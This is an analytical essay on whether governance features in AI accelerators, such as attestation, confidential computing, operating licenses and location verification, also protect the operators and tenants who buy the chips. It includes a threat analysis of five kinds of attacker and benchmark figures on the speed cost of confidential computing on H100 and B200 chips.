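# Do governance features in AI chips also protect the customers who buy them?

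## The features, the threats and the argument for selling them as security

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. But once a chip has left the country, neither its exporter nor the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can reliably learn who holds it. Researchers have therefore proposed *governance features*, which are functions of a chip or its software that let someone other than the chip's owner verify or restrict where or how people use it.

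Most of these functions come from ordinary computer security, where they are meant to protect the customer. Some analysts have concluded that chipmakers could sell them as protection while regulators use them for enforcement. A *co-benefit* is a gain to the customer from a feature that also serves a rule or a regulator. The customer may be an operator, which owns or runs the chips (a cloud provider, for example), or a tenant, which runs work on an operator's chips. The model owner, who owns the model's weights, may be the operator, the tenant or neither. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

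### From power-on to a signed report

The NVIDIA H100, a data-center accelerator, shows how the basic features fit together. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. This part of the chip is its root of trust, because all the later checks depend on it.

When the chip powers on, a security processor starts first. The driver, which is the software on the host computer that operates the accelerator, then sends that processor the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Each piece of firmware carries a digital signature that only the holder of NVIDIA's private signing key could have produced. The processor launches the firmware only if this signature is valid, a check called secure boot. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint,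 Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to piece this sequence together by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip, because most of the system is closed and NVIDIA has published only outlines of it. They could not determine which of two internal processors produces the chip's security reports, as NVIDIA's patents and a talk on the design give different answers.

Secure boot keeps unsigned firmware off the chip, but it gives no evidence to anyone outside the machine. A valid signature also shows only who issued the firmware, so an old version with a known flaw can still have one. A remote tenant who wants to know what a rented chip is running needs attestation, which provides that evidence.

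In attestation, the chip measures the software it has loaded by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The party that wants proof sends the chip a nonce, a new random number that prevents a machine from replaying an old answer. The chip replies with a report of its measurements, signed with a key derived from the identity in its fuses. A developer on NVIDIA's forum lists the checks that follow in the post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The verifier confirms that the chip's certificate leads back to NVIDIA and is still valid, then that the signature on the report matches the certificate. Last, it compares the measurements of the driver and the card's start-up firmware with reference values.

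NVIDIA signs and hosts those reference values, which engineers often call golden measurements, and also runs a verification service that does the comparison. Intel's documentation for a joint set-up with NVIDIA separates three roles: the attester produces the evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on the judgment. The relying party could be a tenant about to upload a model, but the protocol doesn't prevent a government from taking that role.

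*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, points out that attestation improves security only if someone reads the reports and the verifier can grant or withhold privileges based on them. It adds that a hash means little until someone ties it to an audit or to published code. A passing report from an H100 therefore establishes that a genuine chip is running software that NVIDIA has listed, but not that the software is free of flaws or does what a particular tenant or regulator hopes.

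### Confidential computing and operating licenses

Ordinarily a tenant has to trust the operator, whose administrators control the host machine and can read its memory. Confidential computing removes much of the need for that trust by running the work in a hardware-isolated area. On the processor, products such as Intel's TDX encrypt the memory of the tenant's virtual machine. NVIDIA's version extends the protected area to the accelerator and encrypts the link between processor and accelerator. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the accelerator releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed, so the tenant has evidence about where its data is going before any is sent. On systems with several of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, traffic between accelerators is also encrypted.

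The hidden contents can belong to the user or to the model's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes protecting users' data from protecting the model, and a customer may care about only one. A hospital sending patient records to a public model wants to protect the records, while a company placing its own model in someone else's data center wants to protect the model. NVIDIA says that an operator can still switch the machine off and that the design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

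An operating license, a renewable digital permission, goes further than any of these features because the chip slows down or stops working without it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a license, a meter and a throttle. The license sets how much work the chip may do. The meter counts that work, for instance in clock cycles, and the throttle takes effect when the allowance runs out. One published design would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance.

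The issuer signs each license so that operators cannot forge one. A serial number that only counts upward prevents an operator from using the same license twice, and a device number ties the license to one chip. Secure boot already does something similar by refusing to start a chip whose firmware lacks the right signature. Intel has sold a commercial form of licensing, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licenses to unlock functions of a processor they already own. Someone who steals a chip can use it until the current license expires and then needs a new one from an issuer who may know about the theft.

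### Location from the speed of light

Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. GPS suits the task badly, since satellite signals reach the inside of data centers poorly and researchers have built a device that fakes them for about $200. The leading proposals use timing instead. A server at a known place, a *landmark*, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. It follows that

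**distance ≤ 200 km/ms × (round-trip time ÷ 2)**

If a signal takes 10 ms to travel from the server to the chip and back, it has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the same rule but states it in terms of the one-way travel time.

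The result is an upper bound on the chip's distance from the server. Congestion, detours, the chip's own processing time and deliberate delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. An upper bound suits export control, where an official often needs only to rule out one country. If a server is *d* kilometers from the nearest point of that country, an answer in less than *d*/100 milliseconds shows that the chip is elsewhere. At 3,000 km, that means less than 30 ms. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a server in Australia checking chips sold to Indonesia, which lies between Australia and China. A late answer does not prove that the chip has moved, but a cautious regulator would treat the chip as suspect.

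This caution disadvantages honest owners, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, though the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. Between Seoul and Shanghai, the average round trip took about 356 ms. The formula converts that time into a bound of 35,600 km, which excludes nowhere, because no two points on Earth are that far apart. The landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips and well connected to them.

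Radio and satellite links can beat the limit for fiber, because they carry signals at up to about 300 km per millisecond. If a regulator uses that higher figure, the bound is physically impossible to break, but the 10 ms reply then places the chip only within 1,500 km. After a moderate amount of experimenting with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that perhaps more than half of honest checks would then fail. Very short distances avoid the problem. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, the US congressman Bill Foster describes a trusted module that queries nearby accelerators, which must answer in under 10 microseconds. At the speed of light, that puts the accelerator within 1.5 km.

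All of this assumes that the key can't be extracted from the chip. An owner who extracts it can load it into another device, which can then answer the server from an approved country while the chip runs somewhere else, as O'Gara and colleagues note. When the chip does the measuring, the server must also prove its identity. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer at the chip-security firm Rambus on how a private data center could impersonate the distant servers and make a chip appear to be a few milliseconds from one of them.

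Location verification checks where a chip is, while geofencing disables a chip outside an approved area. Tao Burga, a co-author of the CNAS working paper, told the same magazine that a remote shutdown could create new vulnerabilities, whereas verification hardly does. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress to require security mechanisms on exported chips, reflects that distinction. Its text, as quoted by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, rules out any requirement for a kill switch or a geofence.

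### Three threats to customers

Theft of model weights is the threat that AI developers discuss most. Weights are files, and to earn money from them the owner has to decrypt them and load them onto machines connected to the internet. An intruder on those machines, or an administrator with the right access, can quickly copy weights that were very expensive to train. Confidential computing addresses this threat by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach an attested chip.

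Location checks could help trace stolen accelerators that are back in use. IAPS lists this as a use for regulators, and owners would presumably welcome it too. An operating license would lower the price a thief could get for stolen chips.

The remaining threat is altered firmware. An attacker who changes the software that runs beneath all other programs may be able to read data, corrupt results or avoid detection by those programs, and a buyer may receive a chip that was tampered with or counterfeited on the way. Secure boot stops altered firmware from running, and attestation reveals it. According to the Rambus engineer, companies in the supply chain have always wanted to know whether a chip is authentic, whether it was stolen from another system and whether anyone has modified it. Export rules add the question of whether a chip has been diverted, meaning moved after a legal sale to a place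 or user that the rules forbid.

Governments want the same features because a location check can reveal diversion, an attestation report can show that the software enforcing a rule is still in place, and a license requirement can make a diverted chip useless. With better information about individual chips, governments could also apply export controls to particular buyers instead of whole countries.

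### The co-benefit argument

The case for selling these features as security took shape mostly in 2024. Put as a chain of premises, it runs:

1. The features, or most of their parts, already exist on commercial chips.
2. Customers want them for their own protection.
3. The same engineering serves the customer and the regulator.
4. Customer demand can therefore carry part of the cost of adoption.

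CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) argued that the features exist, listing functions that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA had already put on their chips. iPhones use hardware to block unauthorized applications, Google remotely verifies the chips in its own data centers, and multiplayer games use a security chip to guard against cheating. The report sketched a security module, built from such parts, that would block an accelerator if it lacked current firmware or, where a rule required one, a current license.

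The report acknowledged that commercial versions of these features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. It relied more on export policy than on customers to get the work paid for. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would promise chip firms access to foreign markets in return for building the features, which would save public money.

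In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for trusted computing on accelerators and named three properties it hoped for. Owners should be able to verify cryptographically that a chip is authentic and unaltered. Model weights should stay encrypted until they reach the chip. Each chip should have its own cryptographic identity, so that an owner can encrypt weights for particular chips and no other hardware can decrypt them. Because the post is about theft rather than export control, it is better evidence of customer demand than anything written by an advocate of chip governance.

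OpenAI also proposed research into remote kill switches that would isolate a data center or wipe its data after an intrusion. Its hardware chief later asked for kill switches in AI clusters and secure execution paths in accelerators, as TechRadar reported in *The models are really devious*. The 2024 post described confidential computing on accelerators as nascent and its success as far from certain.

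CNAS argued in a December 2024 working paper that research into governance features would also help AI companies guard their models, because "much of the threat model is the same." It cited OpenAI's post and interviews with 32 experts by RAND, a research institute, which found strong agreement that protecting weights required better confidential computing. The argument is most convincing for attacks that involve physical access. The H100's protections do not hold against a skilled attacker with the chip in their possession. Tamper-resistant packaging would hinder such an attacker, whether a corrupt data-center technician trying to copy weights or a smuggler trying to disable a location check.

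The overlap is limited because, as O'Gara and colleagues state, chip security has traditionally protected users, while a governance feature has to treat the user as a possible attacker. A company that buys a tamper-resistant chip to keep intruders out cannot open the chip itself either.

In a later essay, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, made a broader claim about demand. It listed AI developers who want to prove that a model passed a safety test without handing the model over, data centers that want to show nobody has interfered with a customer's work, and customers who want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. It compared the present market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers could not check how far a car had been driven and were reluctant to buy. It proposed putting a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure beside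 the AI chip to check locations, protect weights and detect sabotage.

The same essay undercuts a strong reading of the last premise. It says companies are unlikely to develop this hardware on their own, and still less likely to do it in time, so it asks for a three-year program with about $30 million in funding, after which industry would take over. CNAS also wanted public research money and favorable export licenses. Customers don't pay for everything in any of these accounts. The argument's own sources support a modest version of it, in which buyers may pay for part of the rest once somebody has covered the early development.

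Later events have strengthened the first two premises, though unevenly. NVIDIA now offers customers attestation to confirm that hardware is genuine and to protect valuable models. According to the forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta all run some form of confidential AI service in production. The Trusted Computing Group reported in May 2026 that cloud customers had come to expect continuous, remote proof that their machines are genuine and behaving correctly.

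The versions of these features fit for governance are less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms. It rated software location checks as near-term, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips. Attestation that can resist a state with physical access to the chip still needed research, as did hardware-enforced licenses. Blackwell has since removed one obstacle Ansari identified, the lack of confidential computing across several accelerators. Documented demand is mostly for attestation and confidential computing. Owners who want a kill switch for their own data centers are not necessarily asking for a license that an outside authority can refuse to renew.

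Even if customers want a feature, they may not pay extra for it, or they may pay only for a version too weak to enforce a rule. In either case, their demand would do little to make governance features cheaper to adopt.

If one feature serves both customers and regulators, each may be unsure what it guarantees them. NVIDIA's verification service shows how this could happen. A customer sends the service a report to find out whether a chip is genuine. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA collects the sender's IP address and the chip's unique identity when it handles the request. Together, these give a rough indication of where the chip is. The same exchange that gives the customer a guarantee about its hardware could therefore give a regulator evidence about the customer.

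## Threat analysis: whom each feature protects, and from whom

The co-benefit argument depends heavily on its third premise, that the same engineering serves both the customer and the regulator. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, argues that as chipmakers strengthen the isolated areas that companies use for confidential computing, the firmware that supports export controls can become stronger too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some of the chip features a treaty inspector would want are already common because they improve cybersecurity.

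Whether a governance feature also protects the customer depends on the attacker. Engineers design a security feature against people with a certain kind of access, skill and budget, and they call these assumptions a *threat model*. A feature that stops a remote hacker may do nothing against someone with physical access to the chip.

Suppose a company rents 1,000 accelerators from a foreign operator to run its own model, making it both tenant and model owner. It sends the encrypted weights abroad, and a key service releases the key only after checking the chips' attestation reports.

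### Releasing the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design for this arrangement. In this design, the model owner, the operator and the users who send in data each treat the other two as possible attackers.

The parties need to check the loader program before any chip is switched on. This program runs inside the hardware-isolated area, or *enclave*, where it fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. It can't contain any secrets, because the operator could take it apart and find them. Everyone needs to be able to read its source code, since it will handle one party's weights and another party's prompts. Reading the code isn't enough, though, because whoever compiles the program could add something that isn't in the source. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party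 compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical.

The model owner then encrypts the weights, which can sit in ordinary cloud storage from then on, and writes a policy stating which program, firmware and settings may receive the key. The steps that follow combine the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

1. The operator starts the approved program in an enclave on each server. With eight accelerators to a server, the cluster has 125 servers.
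2. The verifier sends a nonce. The program collects signed evidence from the processor and the accelerators, and adds a temporary public key that it has just created inside the enclave.
3. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the owner's policy. It refuses if the evidence is stale, if the firmware or program is not the expected one, if someone has turned off a security feature, or if the manufacturer has revoked a certificate.
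4. If everything passes, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so the operator's machines can carry the message but can't read it.

The program can now decrypt the weights in protected memory and start answering users.

How well the weights are protected depends largely on where the key service runs. The most convenient place is the operator's own cloud, but then the operator could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, and so could anyone who took over the model owner's administrator account. The owner can remove that risk by running the service on its own machine, but it must then check attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. The service can also run inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the two highest security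 levels defined by RAND effectively require this arrangement. RAND designed those levels for models that state-sponsored groups or the most capable states may try to steal.

Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator has no access to the model keys, the unencrypted weights or the decrypted memory. But the design does not protect against a corrupt administrator of the key service or flaws in the program that runs the model.

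### The hacker and the dishonest employee

A hacker who breaks into the operator's network wants to copy the model's weights. The model owner wants to prevent this, and so does the operator, which would lose customers. If the hacker works for a rival state, a government also wants to prevent the theft, because it would give that state a model trained on chips it is not allowed to buy.

Existing features protect well against this hacker. Confidential computing is designed for the case where the hacker already controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's operating system and the network, and secure boot stops the hacker from replacing the firmware underneath. The rules around the enclave are easier targets. If the model owner approved a flawed loader program and forgot to withdraw the approval, the hacker can start that program and let the key service send it the key. Careful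 administration can close that gap without a stronger chip.

NVIDIA says the biggest risk for model providers is that the owner of the infrastructure steals the weights. A dishonest employee of the operator who works from a keyboard faces the same obstacles as the hacker, but a technician who can open the server does not. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel and AMD encrypt memory to protect it from someone who removes the memory chips and reads them later. Both companies exclude active tampering from their threat models, such as inserting a device between the processor and memory. Researchers have built such a device for under $1,000.

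That exclusion is reasonable if the server is in a guarded building. But attestation shows what code a machine is running, not where the machine is. A firm could tell its customers that it uses a well-known cloud while running their work on a server in its own back room, where its staff could tamper with the machine.

The remedy in *Proof of Cloud* adds a second root of trust. The cloud provider certifies a separate security chip in each server, and the tenant checks that this chip's report and the processor's report come from the same machine. The tenant then has to trust the provider not to attack its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues consider this a fair assumption, since a provider caught doing so would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

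So some customers do want evidence of location, which seems to support the co-benefit argument, but they need a different kind from what export control requires. A timing check that places a chip within 1,000 km of a server may rule out a whole country, but it can't distinguish a guarded data center from a back room in the same city. *Proof of Cloud* can, but it relies on a certificate from the provider, so a regulator who suspects that provider would learn little from it.

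### The thief and the reseller

Next, suppose that a thief steals 200 of the accelerators from a truck before the operator installs them. The accelerators hold no weights yet, so confidential computing has nothing to protect. The operator loses its property, and the model owner has to wait for its cluster.

A lock would help against theft. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes products that do not finish starting up until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer. An operating license would have a similar effect, because the thief could not renew it.

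A lock on a chip doesn't have to be unbreakable. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), which proposes licensing chips through a firmware update, gives priority to stopping attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. Many attackers can't do delicate work with expensive equipment. Even if a good laboratory could open the lock one chip at a time, stealing chips would still be unprofitable for most thieves.

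Now suppose the truck arrives safely. The operator installs all 1,000 accelerators, waits for the inspectors to leave, and secretly sells 200 of them to a buyer in a country that export rules exclude. CNAS describes a similar reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, set them up in a nearby data center to deceive inspectors, and then sent them to China.

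The lock does not prevent diversion, in which the operator who rightfully holds the chips arranges their sale and helps to hide it. The operator knows the secret and can pass it on with the chips. A victim of theft, by contrast, reports the loss and wants the chips to stop working.

A license issuer is more likely to learn of a theft than of a diversion. After a theft, the operator reports the stolen chips' serial numbers and the issuer stops renewing their licenses. After a diversion, nobody reports the chips, and the operator may keep applying for licenses as if they were still in its building. Petrie notes that stolen chips would not run for long, whereas smugglers would have to file false applications. Licensing therefore stops diversion only if the regulator can detect those false applications through inspections or location checks, which theft victims could largely do without. The two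 problems sometimes overlap, since a thief may also sell stolen chips into a prohibited country.

The regulator wants protection from chip resellers, while the model owner has little interest in catching them. The owner would notice if a fifth of its cluster disappeared during the lease, but it has no particular reason to care where the chips go afterwards.

The regulator also needs much stronger hardware than a theft victim, because the buyer of diverted chips can tamper with them in private for years, perhaps with a state's help. Location checks are also harder to protect than secure boot. As Ruiloba Portilla explains, secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, while attestation needs a private key that nobody can read. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting that private key the main security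 issue for location checks.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious licensing design, meant to resist stronger attackers. Petrie plans mainly for a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and beyond that for a state that openly tries to unlock the chips it holds. The design scatters thousands of small circuits across each chip. Each circuit performs a simple but necessary operation and stops when its license runs out, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip.

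In one respect, though, the customer needs stronger security than the regulator. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls only for firmware that reduces the expected number of working smuggled chips. A regulator can tolerate a few failures, but a model owner can't, because any of the 125 servers may hold a complete copy of the weights and a thief needs only one. An attack that takes months for each machine would be useless to a smuggler with thousands of chips to unlock, but very effective for stealing a model. Some hardening work would serve both purposes, but a chip that is secure enough for one may not be secure enough for the other.

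### The owner who breaks a rule

The last attacker is the model owner itself. Suppose the law requires companies to report training runs above a certain size, and the owner secretly does a run above that size on its rented cluster. The regulator wants protection from this, and the operator might too, if the law holds it responsible for its tenants.

The key release does not help the regulator, because the model owner wrote the policy. A report passes when the chips are running what the owner approved, and the owner approved the secret run. The regulator would need a second verifier with its own reference values, and a way to require the owner to submit to it. Both verifiers could use the same signing hardware on the chip, but they would need separate rules for what counts as a pass.

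Confidential computing can make the regulator's job harder, because it prevents an honest operator from seeing and reporting what a tenant is doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* discusses using the same technology to monitor AI work without exposing private data. Baker and colleagues still consider it an open problem to determine what code a workload contains when its owner may have disguised that code.

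How strong the hardware must be depends on who holds the chips. The rented cluster is in someone else's building, so if the operator is honest, the model owner can attack only through software. If the operator colludes with the model owner, or if the model owner has its own chips, the regulator needs hardware as resistant to physical attack as it would need against a reseller.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights out of its own reach from the start of training. This protects the company from its employees and from intruders using their accounts. But the company can drop a restriction it chose for itself, so this wouldn't be enough for a regulator.

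Honest owners may also pay for proof that they follow the rules. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that importers of American chips could use verification to show that they are using the chips as they said they would. This demand is real, especially if the proof makes it easier to buy more chips. But it will come mainly from owners who intend to follow the rules, since those who plan to break them have no reason to buy the feature. Voluntary sales would therefore tend to miss the chips that worry the regulator.

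The table sets out the five cases.

| Attacker | Who wants protection | What helps | How strong it must be | Do customer and regulator share this adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Model owner, operator and, for important models, the government | Secure boot, attestation, confidential computing | Must resist attacks through software and the network, as current products aim to | Yes |
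| Dishonest employee of the operator | Model owner; also an operator that wants to reassure its tenants | Confidential computing; proof that the server is in a guarded data center | As above for an administrator; must resist physical tampering for a technician | Yes, where the government also wants the weights kept safe |
| Thief who takes chips in transit | Operator, as the buyer | A lock that opens with the buyer's secret; an operating license | Breaking it must cost more per chip than the thief can earn | Largely, since stolen chips may also end up with forbidden users |
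| Operator who secretly resells chips | Regulator; the model owner only weakly, during the lease | Location verification, inspections, a license whose issuer checks applications | Must resist a well-funded laboratory, perhaps a state, with unlimited time | No, the operator is the customer |
| Model owner who breaks a rule | Regulator; sometimes the operator | Attestation judged by the regulator's own standards; a license | Must resist software attacks if an honest operator holds the chips; otherwise as for the reseller | No, the model owner is the customer |

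The regulator and a customer want the same protection when the attacker is a thief, or an untrusted operator whom the customer also fears. Their interests diverge when the suspect is the chip's owner or the tenant that decides what the chip runs, and no owner pays to be protected from itself. The reseller's row also shows that "the customer" can be ambiguous. A tenant may welcome features that keep its weights from a foreign operator, but the operator buys the chips.

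### The tension in CNAS's account

CNAS claims that AI developers and governments face much the same threat model, but also that commercial versions of the features are not usually built to stop a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the chip. These claims are in tension because, if the threats are so alike, it is odd that the market has not already produced hardware strong enough for export control.

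Both claims can be true, because the first is about what leading AI developers need and the second is about what most customers buy. A developer worried about foreign spies has to plan for a bribed technician, and RAND's two highest security levels call for protection against physical attacks. But most tenants accept a product that doesn't protect against such attacks and rely on the operator's guards and reputation instead. Few of them own a model that a state would want, or could sell a stolen one to a state. The shared threat model therefore fairly describes demand from a small number of companies with very valuable weights. These companies may be rich enough to pay for research, but their needs don't show that ordinary buyers would pay for the same protection in every chip.

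Even stronger hardware would not protect the customer in every case. CNAS is right that tamper-resistant packaging would hinder both spies and smugglers. But CNAS also counts as an "adversary" anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on the chip, including a company that wants to evade regulations. The firm that bought the chip can therefore be the adversary, and the packaging is then there to stop that firm from tampering with its own chip.

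CNAS addresses part of this by matching the strength of the hardware to the setting, which may be minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. Where inspectors can visit occasionally, hardware that permanently shows signs of tampering may be enough. This would deter an operator who needs to appear compliant, and a model owner could also benefit if the inspectors shared their findings. It would do little against a government that seized the whole cluster and didn't care who knew.

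### Who can change or stop the chip

Customers and regulators may therefore use the same parts and still disagree about who should control them. In the rented cluster, that disagreement would be about who signs the firmware, who can force an update and who can switch a chip off.

The manufacturer signs the firmware, and neither the operator that bought the chips nor the tenant can do so. NVIDIA labels its own cloud verifier "Most Secure" among the options for attestation. The security firm CENSUS tested this kind of system and found that the basic attestation steps worked as expected, but that outsiders could not independently verify the firmware the checks rely on and that the signing process concentrated trust in the vendors. Customers already accept this dependence because a manufacturer has strong commercial reasons to keep their chips secure.

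Licensing brings in a government regulator. In Petrie's 2024 proposal, the regulator signs each license with its private key, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its firmware. The chip accepts any firmware the manufacturer signs, so a later version could contain another regulator's key or no license check at all. The regulator therefore has to rely on the manufacturer, and the foreign operator has to worry about any government that can give the manufacturer orders. Petrie's 2025 design wires the regulator's public key permanently into the chip. The manufacturer can't replace it afterwards, but neither can anyone else, even if the regulator loses control of the matching private key.

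Updates are less one-sided today. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product documents that the H100 has rollback protection, which stores the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. Once that number goes up, the owner cannot return to a version below it. But an owner who never installs the update can keep using the old firmware. Petrie suggests getting a licensing update onto chips already sold by legally requiring it, or by making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

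CNAS's proposed security module would block any chip that lacks current firmware, so that users would have "no choice but to update". Customers would benefit somewhat because updates would fix known flaws sooner, but an update can also add a restriction that the buyer never agreed to.

A forced firmware update could also interrupt the rented cluster. New firmware produces new measurements, and the key service releases the key only for measurements listed in its policy. If an update reached all 125 servers overnight, none of them could obtain the key again after restarting until someone added the new values to the policy. The model owner could in effect refuse to send its weights to the updated chips, but would have no say over the update. The operator would have no control over either, and its chips might not run at all without the new firmware.

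Governance features shift the power to disable a chip more than any other power. At present the operator can shut the chips off, and the tenant accepts that risk by renting. With an operating license, an outside body can stop the chips even when the operator and the tenant both want them to run. CNAS says that its version doesn't imply a remote shutdown at will and that it doesn't advocate one. A license does give notice, because the chip keeps working until its allowance runs out, but the notice can be short. The sample license in Petrie's 2024 paper covers 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which at 2 billion cycles a second would last a little under six days. Petrie says that regulators could delay licenses broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system, in which case an operator that had broken no rule would lose the use of its chips within a week.

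A license also exposes the operator to new accidents and attacks. In the 2025 design, every circuit's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so after a power cut the cluster would need new licenses before it could do any work. Petrie assumes about 1,000 circuits per chip and two licenses per circuit per day, or 2 million licenses a day for the 1,000 accelerators. If the connection to the issuer failed, the chips would run only until their current allowances expired. Someone could steal the authorization keys and issue unlimited licenses, or destroy every copy of the keys and permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups and requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the keys. Even so, the operator would depend on the security of an issuer it neither chose nor controls.

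## Laboratory evidence: how well the protections hold and what they cost in speed

The threat analysis was based on the assumptions that the features work as designed and that customers can leave them on without losing too much speed. Researchers have partly tested both by measuring how much confidential computing slows a chip, how closely a timing check can locate a machine, and what it costs to defeat the protections with a physical attack.

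### Speed

Secure boot runs only at start-up, but confidential computing slows a job for as long as it runs, because the machine must encrypt the traffic to and from the accelerator. If the slowdown is large, customers will turn the protection off, and they are unlikely to pay extra for it.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared the speed of two open models with the protection on and off, using a single H100 in Google's cloud. With the protection on, Mistral-7B (7 billion weights), receiving 10 requests a second, slowed by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion weights), receiving 5 requests a second, slowed by 17.5%. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides them by the lower, protected speed. The first token also took 22% longer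 to arrive from Mistral and 28% longer from Qwen.

The protected chip also reached its limit sooner. With Qwen, its output stopped growing at about 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected chip's output kept growing until about 40. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar systems to start by reserving 15–25% more capacity. They ran their tests with the virtual machine's secure boot switched off. This probably has little effect on speed, but it means they did not time a fully secured system.

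Results on the newer Blackwell chips vary much more. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the tests in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* on one server with eight B200 accelerators. They kept the disks, models and chips the same and changed only whether the protection was on. The table gives both studies' results as a share of normal throughput. Neither study covers Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's generation after Blackwell.

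| Accelerators | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard serving software, 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on modified software, up to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
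| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) on modified software, 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training a model with 41 billion weights | 12%, or about 20% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |

Most of the spread comes from communication, since the calculations inside the accelerator run at almost full speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor sends the accelerator a series of small jobs. Submitting a job took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command itself has to be encrypted. The added time per token is therefore roughly

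**extra time per step = number of jobs × 12 microseconds**

In one test, a model with 9 billion weights served eight requests at once and needed about 185 jobs per step. The formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, which cut the chip's throughput by a third.

This delay stays the same regardless of how much calculation each job contains. If the operator batches more requests together and a step takes 15 milliseconds, the 2.28-millisecond delay reduces throughput by only 13%. A larger model should also lengthen each step, making the delay a smaller share of it. The H100 results seem to contradict this, since the larger model lost more throughput. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token, so its steps may be short for its size. Wang and colleagues did not break down where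 the time was spent, and they tested the two models at different request rates, so their results don't establish how model size affects the loss.

The losses of 34–39% also come from how finished tokens are copied back to the processor. Serving software normally copies each token while the accelerator starts on the next one. Under confidential computing, the copy blocks everything else, so the accelerator has to wait. With 64 simultaneous requests, the B200 was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. It drew less power while it waited, but by the paper's figures each token took about 29% more energy.

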